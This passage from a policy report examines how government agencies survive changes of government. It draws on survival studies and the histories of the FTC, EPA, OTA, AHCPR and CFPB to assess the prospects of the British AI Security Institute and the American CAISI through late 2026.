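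Politics also affects what counts as failure. In the early 1950s, investigators found improper outside influence on loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted that it had a problem, but Democrats mostly wanted to reorganise it, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

### An agency's age

Theories about what happens to an agency after its founders leave differ on whether it becomes safer with age. Anthony Downs, in a 1967 book on bureaucracy, thought that it does, because an older bureau has had time to build up a clientele. Theories of agency design like Terry Moe's suggest instead that the founders protect an agency best at the start, and that it becomes more exposed as their coalition breaks up.

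Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern. They assumed that a politician who creates an agency does not know how competent or loyal it will be. She learns mostly from rare events, usually bad ones such as scandals or accidents. Because one failure might be bad luck, and closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, she waits until her estimate of the agency's harm is clearly above the cost of closing it. Few agencies should therefore be abolished soon after they are created. The risk of abolition should rise as evidence against bad agencies builds up, then fall once most of the surviving agencies are good.

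They tested this on a revised version of Lewis's data that left out the temporary agencies and some doubtful cases. Of its 398 agencies, 227 (57 per cent) had ended, and the median survival time was 12 years. The hazard did rise and then fall. In one of their models, a shape parameter below 1 means that the hazard rises before it falls, while one above 1 means that it falls from the beginning, as Downs's argument implies. They estimated the parameter at 0.74 (standard error 0.05).

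The age at which the risk peaks is less clear. Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years after founding in their abstract, but at 12 in their conclusion. When they estimated each year of age separately, the risk peaked in either the second or the fifth year, and they could not tell which. The odds of closure in year five were about twice those in year one, but the difference is barely significant at the 10 per cent level. The evidence is stronger for the later decline in risk than for the early rise.

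AISI and CAISI turned three in November 2026. They have already passed the point of highest risk if the risk of abolition peaks in an agency's second year, but not if it peaks in the fifth or twelfth.

In the same study, agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. The likely reason is that closure costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance and often has to keep doing the work somewhere else. Hazel O'Leary, the Energy Secretary, made this argument to Congress in 1996 against a Republican plan to abolish her department. The result weakened when Carpenter and Lewis also allowed for the number of new agencies founded each year. In any case, a large deficit would do little to protect an office as small as CAISI, which is cheap to close.

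### Statutes and executive decisions

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by executive action. His explanation was that only the legislature can abolish a statutory agency, and that such an agency can more easily win support on the committees that write its law and budget.

Carpenter and Lewis divided executive action into several types. They found that the hazard of abolition was about 65 per cent lower for an agency founded by statute than for one founded by a president's executive order, and about 32 per cent lower for one founded by a department's own order. The American institute falls between the two executive categories, because the Commerce Department founded it to carry out President Biden's order. If it counts as founded by the department, its hazard is still about twice that of an agency founded by statute.

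Kaufman, however, found no difference between statutory and other agencies. He had only 27 deaths to study, compared with more than 200 in the later studies, so he could easily have missed a difference.

The harder problem is cause and effect. Congress doesn't hand out statutes at random. An agency with strong support is more likely to get one, and strong support would help it to survive anyway. Suppose there are 100 agencies with strong support and 100 with weak support. The strong ones have a hazard of 2 per cent a year and the weak ones 6 per cent, and a statute makes no difference to either. If 80 of the strong agencies have statutes but only 20 of the weak ones do, the average hazards are

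with a statute: (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2.8 per cent,

without one: (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.2 per cent.

Agencies created by statute again seem to face about half the risk of abolition that other agencies face, even though the law has protected none of them. Lewis controlled for an agency's size and whether it was meant to be temporary, but he had no measure of how much support it had.

A statute almost certainly helps an agency survive in the United States, where laws are hard to repeal. But the bills to write CAISI into law would probably lower its risk of being abolished by less than half, unless the effort to pass them also won it new supporters.

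Lewis also concluded that if later governments often abolish agencies, founders who accepted a clumsier agency in return for protection may not get that protection, which is a problem for Moe's argument. He suggested that detailed laws or special budget arrangements might protect a policy better than the design of the agency does. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines whether agencies that Congress has shielded from the president outlast the others. If they do, presidents end up with many agencies they cannot direct.

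### Programmes and their budgets

An agency can survive after its main programme ends. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) therefore tracked federal programmes instead of agencies. They found that Congress often ends or restructures programmes, and also changes their funding significantly.

One argument is that a programme is in most danger when the parties' shares of seats differ greatly from those in the Congress that passed it. This can happen without a change of majority. If a party's share of the House falls from 65 to 52 per cent, the party keeps control, but many of the programme's original supporters have gone. A fall from 51 to 49 per cent changes control but leaves the membership almost the same. On this view, a programme can lose its protection gradually, without a clear defeat in any one election.

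Congress never passed a statute creating the American institute, so the institute has no original coalition to compare with the present one. If Congress did pass one, the argument would imply that a law with votes from both parties is safer than one passed by a single party, because an ordinary swing in seats removes fewer of its supporters.

### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

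A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so an agency's defenders rarely control a separate branch of government. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) used survival models like Lewis's to study Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Executive agencies carry out a department's work, such as issuing driving licences, and each has its own chief executive and published targets.

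One study of British agencies found that ministers tend to make their mark by abolishing agencies that earlier ministers created. An agency can therefore be at risk after a reshuffle as well as an election, since a new minister from the same party may still want an achievement of her own.

Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. This counts somewhat against Daniel Carpenter's theory that a good reputation protects an agency, but it doesn't refute it, because an agency can meet its targets without impressing the people whose opinions affect its survival.

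Ministers tended to close their predecessors' agencies, and heavy media attention strengthened that tendency. This does not necessarily contradict Barry Weingast's model, in which an agency does better when voters care about its subject. Weingast was writing about what voters reward, while press coverage may be hostile or may make closing an agency a better way for a minister to get noticed. AISI has had a lot of coverage for its size. If the British finding applies to it, that publicity, whatever its benefits, increases the risk that a minister who did not found the institute will close it.

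Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat protected from abolition. AISI could seek the same protection by charging developers for tests, but it would then depend on the companies it examines, which could refuse to pay after a bad result. This dependence would also move it closer to client politics.

AISI differs from the agencies that James and colleagues studied. It issues no licences and serves few members of the public directly, so a minister who closed it would face fewer complaints. But governments of both parties have publicly supported it, and a minister may hesitate to abolish something her own prime minister has praised.

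### Testing Wilson with agency deaths

None of these studies sorts agencies by who bears the burdens and who benefits. They measure changes of party or minister, an agency's age, its legal form and, in Britain, its performance. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to include support from interest groups, but that would have required more than 6,500 measurements, one for each agency in each year.

An easier test would classify each agency once, at its founding, using testimony and press reports from that time, and then compare the risk of abolition across Wilson's four kinds. Carpenter and Lewis's data would require only 398 classifications. This test would miss later changes in an agency's politics, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board's.

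Even this test would reveal little about capture. An agency that serves its industry has a powerful defender and may therefore last longer, so a count of abolished agencies would treat it as a success. Such counts also miss agencies that survive with almost no money. Carpenter and Lewis left these cases out, arguing that they are rare and often lead to formal closure anyway. Wilson's argument suggests that this kind of neglect is the main danger for an institute that only does voluntary testing.

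## Five agencies after their founders left

Journalists, officials and scholars have described in detail how five American agencies came under serious attack between 1979 and 2026, including who attacked each agency, who defended it, and how much of its work continued. Counts of abolished agencies leave out this information. Three of the five regulate companies. The other two, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, could only do research and give advice, which makes them the most similar to AISI and CAISI.

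### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices. Its original founders were long gone by the 1970s, but the consumer movement gave it something like a second founding. In early 1980, the law professor Ernest Gellhorn described how consumer pressure led the Nixon administration to revive the commission, and how Congress gave it more powers by 1975. In 1977, President Carter made Michael Pertschuk its chairman. Pertschuk had run the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, where he worked on the consumer laws of the 1960s, including the car safety law.

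By then the commission had some popular achievements. It had given people three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman and had made advertisers substantiate their claims, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Curbing the FTC*. Under Pertschuk it also considered a ban on television advertising aimed at children and pursued rules for funeral homes and used-car dealers. Each proposal would have cost one industry a lot and benefited each consumer a little. Because the commission pursued them all at once, it made many enemies. Cereal manufacturers, sugar companies, broadcasters, car dealers and large retailers such as Sears all joined the campaign to restrain it.

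The FTC had a statute, but Congress also had to renew its authority to spend money every three years. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the renewal bill the commission's "Achilles' heel" and describes how business groups concentrated on it. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress who wanted the power to veto FTC rules held up the commission's funding. On 1 May 1980 the money ran out and the commission closed for a day. According to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025), the FTC was the first federal agency to shut down under the legal opinion that still governs lapses in funding.

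Four weeks later, the law that ended the dispute renewed the funding but reduced the FTC's authority over funeral homes, children's advertising and product standards, and let Congress veto its rules. Carter had defended the commission. In his signing statement, *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (Carter, 1980), he credited Pertschuk with helping to work out a compromise that let the commission go on protecting consumers. Pertschuk (1981) was more bitter. He thought business had used the respectable case for deregulating railways and airlines to attack rules whose only real fault was that they threatened profits. He was not neutral, but the industries he named did have a lot to lose.

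The FTC survived with fewer people and a narrower task. Its staff fell from about 1,700 in 1980 to about 900 in 1989, mostly under President Reagan, who had criticised the commission during his campaign. It dropped the children's advertising proposal. But it kept some influence. The Supreme Court ended the congressional veto in 1983, and a rule requiring funeral homes to give customers itemised prices took effect the next year. The commission still exists, but only two of its five seats were filled in November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026).

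This supports James Q. Wilson's expectation that an agency will attract organised opponents when it targets particular industries. It doesn't support the idea that an agency gets into trouble because its entrepreneur leaves, since Pertschuk was still chairman. In 1983, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued instead that the senators who had encouraged the FTC's activism left the subcommittee overseeing it in the late 1970s, and that their successors opposed that activism. Timothy Muris, who later chaired the FTC, disputed their evidence that Congress controlled the commission so closely. If Weingast and Moran were right, the important departures were from the Senate subcommittee.

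### The Environmental Protection Agency

President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 by combining offices from several departments. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the main pollution laws, came closest to being its policy entrepreneur in Congress. Carmakers, power companies and other polluting industries bore the costs, and everyone benefited from cleaner air. The EPA has no founding statute, but laws such as the Clean Air Act give it specific duties, so a president who neglects those duties can be breaking the law.

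In May 1981 Anne Gorsuch, a conservative state legislator from Colorado, became head of the agency under Reagan. Mother Jones (2018) reports that by September she had cut 3,200 jobs and 22 per cent of the budget. The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges* reports that the same budget cut took almost two years, during which the agency lost nearly 20 per cent of its staff. The second account better fits the agency's headcount, which fell from about 13,000 in 1980 to under 11,000 in 1983.

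People disagreed at the time about how to measure the cuts. In Resources' published discussion *The EPA Today and Yesterday*, one speaker pointed out that Reagan's latest request for the EPA was a third below Carter's final request. Another replied that the comparison was meaningless because every outgoing president asks for more than Congress will ever approve. The first speaker's other figure avoids this objection because its baseline is actual spending: Reagan wanted almost 50 per cent less for EPA research than the agency had spent in 1981.

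The EPA had defenders with money and staff of their own. *An Era of Limits*, an article in Resources, describes how eleven national environmental groups responded to Reagan's February 1982 budget by publishing an alternative that cost 7.5 per cent more. The article suggests that the popularity of environmental programmes may have saved them from cuts as deep as those to programmes for the poor. The threat of cuts also helped the groups to recruit. The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, which a strict version of Mancur Olson's free-rider argument would not predict.

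Congress had the power to investigate. It had recently added Superfund, a programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, to the EPA's work, and House committees suspected Gorsuch of mismanaging the programme. She withheld documents on Reagan's instructions, and in December 1982 the House held her in contempt. She resigned in March 1983, and staff celebrated with eight cases of champagne, according to The New Republic.

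Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first head in 1970. By 1987 the agency had more than 13,000 employees again. It had resumed enforcement, and Congress had strengthened the Superfund law.

Of the five agencies, the EPA recovered most fully. Its recovery fits Weingast's view that an agency can revive once politicians gain from defending it, and Anthony Downs's expectation of renewed activity after a scandal. It also fits Wilson's account of advocacy groups and congressional subcommittees as checks on capture. But the scandal broke while Democrats controlled the House and could demand documents. If Republicans had controlled it, Gorsuch might have stayed much longer.

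### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on scientific and technical questions. Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, promoted the idea in the 1960s and became the office's first director after Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress founded the office mainly to get technical advice independent of the executive branch. Some members worried from the start that it would duplicate the work of other agencies.

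The office couldn't compel anybody, and taxpayers bore the cost. In 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, or about eight cents for each American, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). It produced around 50 publications a year. Its board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. In Wilson's terms its politics were majoritarian, much like CAISI's.

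Republicans won Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. No industry needed to campaign against the OTA. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, was the chief advocate of closing it, according to Vic Fazio, a former Democratic congressman quoted in The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*. Fazio thought the attraction was symbolic, and the budget figures support him. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, according to AIP (1995), and closing the OTA would provide only about a ninth of that. But members could say that they had abolished one of their own agencies before asking others to make sacrifices.

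The office had supporters in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, proposed moving it into the Library of Congress with about a third less money, and the House narrowly agreed. Sternberg reports in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* that the OTA's director also went to see Senator Arlen Specter, hoping he would help in the Senate. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the compromise, and the office closed on 30 September 1995.

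Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* points out that the office still exists in statute and that its last appropriation paid for closing it down. But the OTA has had no staff or money for three decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took up part of the OTA's work and set up a technology assessment team in 2019.

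The OTA closed despite its good reputation. Shortly before the closure, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995) described the agency as widely praised for impartial advice but little known to the public. Its closure counts somewhat against Daniel Carpenter's theory, although only one of the OTA's audiences controlled its budget. The case is stronger evidence for Wilson's expectation of neglect. It also fits Eric Patashnik's argument that a reform is vulnerable when nobody has invested in keeping it.

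### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) had the same legal weakness and a much angrier opponent. Congress created it in 1989 to fund research on which medical treatments work. The physician John Wennberg had shown that doctors in similar towns performed the same operation at very different rates, which suggested that many patients were having unnecessary operations. Senator George Mitchell sponsored the legislation.

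The agency also convened panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published one on low back pain, despite rumours that a surgical company would sue to stop it, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *Federal Low Back Pain Guidelines Released*. The panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and recommended that patients try other options before it. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* says back surgeons "went wild". An association of back surgeons then campaigned for Congress to defund the agency, according to a 2003 *Health Affairs* article quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

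A doctor could ignore the guideline without breaking any rule. But insurers, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, could use it to decide which operations to pay for. About a decade later, Americans were spending more than $16 billion a year on back surgery. On that figure, if guidelines led insurers to refuse one operation in twenty, surgeons, hospitals and device makers would lose

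0.05 × $16 billion = $800 million

a year, about five times the agency's whole budget at the time of the fight. The benefits of avoiding needless surgery would be spread among patients, most of whom did not yet know they would have back pain, and everyone who paid insurance premiums. A body with no power to compel anyone had entered entrepreneurial politics because other people could act on its advice.

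The surgeons found allies among House Republicans, who were looking for agencies to close and connected the AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health care plan. Researchers and moderate Republican senators defended the agency. It survived, but Congress cut its budget from roughly $160 million to $125 million for 1996.

Its director protected the agency by ending the work that had caused the trouble, which was writing guidelines. In 1996 it turned instead to reviewing evidence and collecting other organisations' guidelines. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy". Its budget later grew well beyond the 1995 level. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into a new office.

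So the agency kept its organisation and recovered its money but lost one of its most useful tasks. It also lost influence, because doctors and insurers can ignore a review of the evidence more easily than a recommendation. Terry Moe's theory fits the outcome fairly well, since the agency's opponents helped shape what survived. The case also qualifies Wilson's prediction that an institute without powers is in more danger from neglect than from attack. The prediction holds only while the institute's findings do not cost anyone much money. AISI or CAISI might face a similar attack if large buyers began to refuse models that had done badly in tests.

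### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The founders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried harder than any of the others to protect their agency. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a safety commission for financial products in her 2007 article *Unsafe at Any Rate*. The title echoed Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Like Nader, she argued that the government let companies sell a dangerous product, in this case mortgages that were likely to ruin the borrower, even though it did not let them sell toasters that caught fire. The financial crisis of 2008 gave her the kind of opportunity that Wilson described. Congress created the bureau in 2010, over the objections of banks and other lenders who would bear the cost.

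Warren helped set up the CFPB but never became its director, because Republican senators opposed her. She won a Senate seat in 2012, which let her keep defending the bureau after she left.

The law let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, without asking Congress each year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) gives the annual limit as $598 million in fiscal year 2013, rising to $785 million in 2024. The law also gave the bureau a single director whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, which meant a president could take control of the bureau by replacing the director. The Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

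President Trump did so in February 2025, when he made Russell Vought acting director. Vought had helped write a conservative policy agenda that called on Congress to abolish the CFPB. He ordered the staff to stop work. In April, about 1,400 employees received notices of layoffs that would have left roughly 200 staff, according to KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026).

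The employees' union sued, arguing that the president could not end the bureau or certain of its functions on his own because Congress had mandated both. Nobody could make that argument for CAISI. A district judge thought the union would probably win on this point and blocked mass layoffs while the case continued, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026). The administration then proposed a smaller cut, down to 556 employees. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let that plan start immediately. Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reports that in July the bureau and the union agreed to put layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed a new director.

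The protected funding turned out to be less secure. In July 2025 Congress cut the limit for that fiscal year by 46 per cent, from $823 million to $446 million, through a budget law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Vought also argued that the bureau could not draw money because the Federal Reserve was operating at a loss. The CFPB received nothing in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). After a judge ordered Vought to request money, the bureau received $145 million in the second quarter, and it requested $75.8 million for the third. A judge in California ruled in March 2026 that the bureau had to keep requesting funds, and the administration appealed, according to The MortgagePoint's *CFPB Plans Return-to-Office Recall as Legal and Funding Battles Intensify* (2026).

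The fullest account of the results is GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026. By July 2026 the bureau had lost almost 40 per cent of its staff since January 2025, entirely through retirements and voluntary departures. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, a newsletter critical of the administration, gives GAO's underlying figures as 1,748 employees in January 2025 and 1,069 in July 2026. The courts could forbid layoffs, but they could not stop employees from leaving voluntarily. If the administration carries out its plan, almost half of the remaining staff will also go.

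The bureau's work shrank faster than its staff. It closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Under its new priorities it started one enforcement case, whereas it had previously started between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce burdens on business and respect the limits of its legal authority. It reported to Congress that it was concentrating on fraud with identifiable victims, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). Even if one accepts those priorities, a single new case suggests that the bureau has nearly stopped bringing enforcement cases, which is one of its main jobs.

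Others are taking over some of the bureau's enforcement work. New York's attorney general filed suits similar to two that the bureau had dropped, and private lawyers are preparing to bring others. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A sympathetic Congress can hold hearings and refuse further cuts, but it cannot easily make a reluctant director open cases. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the bureau may not regain its former importance until the next president takes office in January 2029.

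Both the founders' precautions and the new president's response fit Moe's theory. The statute kept the bureau in existence and slowed the loss of staff, but it did little to protect the bureau's task.

### Comparing the five

The table summarises what happened to each agency. It leaves out influence, which no single figure captures.

| Agency | Existence | Money or staff | Original task | Main defenders |
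|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Continues | Staff fell from about 1,700 in 1980 to about 900 in 1989 | Narrower | President Carter and some members of Congress |
| EPA | Continues | Staff fell by about a sixth by 1983 and recovered by 1987 | Resumed | Environmental groups and House committees |
| OTA | On paper only | Budget fell from $22 million to nothing | Ended, though GAO later took up part of it | A few members of Congress from both parties |
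| AHCPR | Continued under a new name, until at least 2025 | Budget fell by about a fifth in 1996, then grew | Continued without guidelines | Researchers and moderate Republican senators |
| CFPB | Continues | Staff fell by 39 per cent by July 2026 | Mostly suspended | Staff union, state attorneys general and courts |

The OTA and the AHCPR make the most useful comparison, because the same Congress tried to close both in the same year and neither could compel anyone to act. The AHCPR survived, even though surgeons were lobbying against it and no industry was lobbying against the OTA. It paid for research at universities across the country, so many people would have lost grants if it had closed. The OTA's closure hurt its 190 employees, and otherwise mostly members of Congress, who could get some advice elsewhere.

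Survival also depended on who could block the closure. The AHCPR belonged to an executive department, and President Clinton could veto the bill that funded it. Presidents usually leave Congress's own budget to Congress, so once the House and Senate had agreed to stop paying for the OTA, it had no defender in another branch of government. The president was hostile to the EPA, but the House was friendly. The president and Congress were both hostile to the CFPB, but the law gave it duties that a court could enforce. Congress could withhold the OTA's money to undo any duty that the office's statute placed on Congress.

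Two of the four agencies that survived did so partly by giving something up. The FTC kept its funding in a bill that restricted its authority, and the AHCPR's director abandoned guidelines to save the rest of the agency. The OTA had little it could give up to satisfy its opponents, because nobody objected strongly to any one part of its work.

These comparisons are weak evidence. Only the OTA was closed, so any difference between it and the other four agencies could explain why, including its small size and its place inside Congress. The five cases also aren't independent. The attacks on the FTC and the EPA were part of the same reaction against regulation, and the new Republican majority of 1995 targeted both the OTA and the AHCPR. The five cases therefore come from only three political episodes, all American.

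The five are also famous because opponents attacked them. Suppose a government has 100 small advisory bodies, opponents attack five of them, and one of those five closes. Someone who studies only the attacked bodies will find a closure rate of 20%, although the rate for all 100 is 1%. The histories are therefore better evidence of what helps an agency once it is attacked than of how likely an attack is. They also leave out agencies that lost their purpose so quietly that nobody wrote about them.

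## The American and British institutes after changes of government

The British and American institutes began in the same month with much the same task, and both founding governments lost power within 15 months. Neither institute had a statute. These similarities make them a better-matched pair than the Office of Technology Assessment and the AHCPR, although two cases are too few to determine which of their differences mattered. Both institutes still existed at the start of December 2026. By then the British prime minister was asking AISI to publish its warnings, while the American administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its test results.

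### CAISI under the Trump administration

The American institute kept testing models after its founders left and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer, describes the institute's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting models to do what people intend.

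CAISI had a much harder time in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

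In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, so the agreements may have stayed in force, but outsiders could no longer learn the results. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. The reports had not resumed by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

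CAISI also had little say in the government's biggest decisions about particular models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the President, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall held technical meetings with the company and officials, but CAISI's tests appear to have had little effect on the result.

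This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety. But the Associated Press independently reports that the office's top post is vacant and that the office has stopped publishing. Those facts alone suggest that it has little control over its own work.

### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 left access to new models voluntary. According to Transformer, officials were still arguing over voluntary standards for models, and CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role.

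Control of CAISI was meanwhile moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October citing The Information, reports a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

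Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that an office closer to the President could gain prominence and money. Both could happen. An adviser who briefs the President every week may have more influence than one who publishes reports, but be unable to tell anyone else what the tests found. That would be bad for the public, which cannot check whether the government acted on a warning unless the findings are published.

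TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes a late-September executive order directing departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. By 12 October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

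The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, is a separate body led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from CAISI. The Force reports to the President and Wiles, so the CAISI officials who move to the White House would work under different people.

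Its task still overlaps with CAISI's. It will assess the risks of AI, review how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend what the federal government should do. Trump also wants it to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has 120 days, so his report is due around the start of February 2027. He could recommend a bigger role for CAISI or give the work to an intelligence agency that publishes even less.

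### CAISI's budget

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because they count different things.

| Money for CAISI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over two years | Counted in its 2026 funding |
| Fiscal 2027 budget request | $28 million | Requested by the administration |
| House codification bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
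| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn, June 2026 |

The statement that accompanied the 2026 law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement. "Up to" $10 million of that is for CAISI, so Congress set no minimum for CAISI. Adding half of the loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million.

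The budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is surprising after the events of April to June. It would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). It would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. An administration that wanted CAISI to wither would be unlikely to request such an increase while cutting the laboratories.

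CAISI would use the money to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which continues its original work, and to analyse advanced Chinese models. Another stated purpose was to promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An office with that aim has some reason not to publish results that make American models look bad.

Congress had not decided on the requested $28 million by mid-November. Some House members had asked the leaders of the appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work in full, in an April letter that ARI (2026), an advocacy group, put on its website. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its bills until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields it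 supports at NIST and other science agencies.

### Bills to write CAISI into law

Members of both parties want to write CAISI into statute. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, so the effort began under Biden.

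The Senate bill would have NIST develop ways to test attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, as well as safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber threats. It would also make technical experts easier to hire and require a review of federal rules that may be holding back AI innovation. Its sponsors describe the standards as voluntary.

The House Science Committee approved its own bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 25 June with no votes against, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, rename CAISI again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

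An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money, so if Congress authorised $20 million and then appropriated $10 million, CAISI would have $10 million. The $20 million authorisation is also lower than the President's request. Transformer attributes the figure to a House rule that keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure.

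The unanimous vote fits the classification of voluntary testing as majoritarian politics with some benefits for clients. The bill would not require developers to do anything, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A longer draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was received much less well. It would have had CAISI license and oversee independent auditors, and required developers to have an auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. Transformer attributes the poor reception to a different part of the draft, which would have overridden more state AI laws than most Democrats could accept, so CAISI's added powers may not have been the reason.

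A statute would probably not have helped CAISI much in 2026. Transformer argues that codification would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI, and that greater stability might attract more talent. That is probably true, but nobody tried to abolish it. The administration removed its head, stopped its reports and paid little attention to its tests. A legal duty to publish assessments could have given a court something to enforce, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's duties did. A general instruction to test models would not have kept Burns in his job or made the White House listen to Fall.

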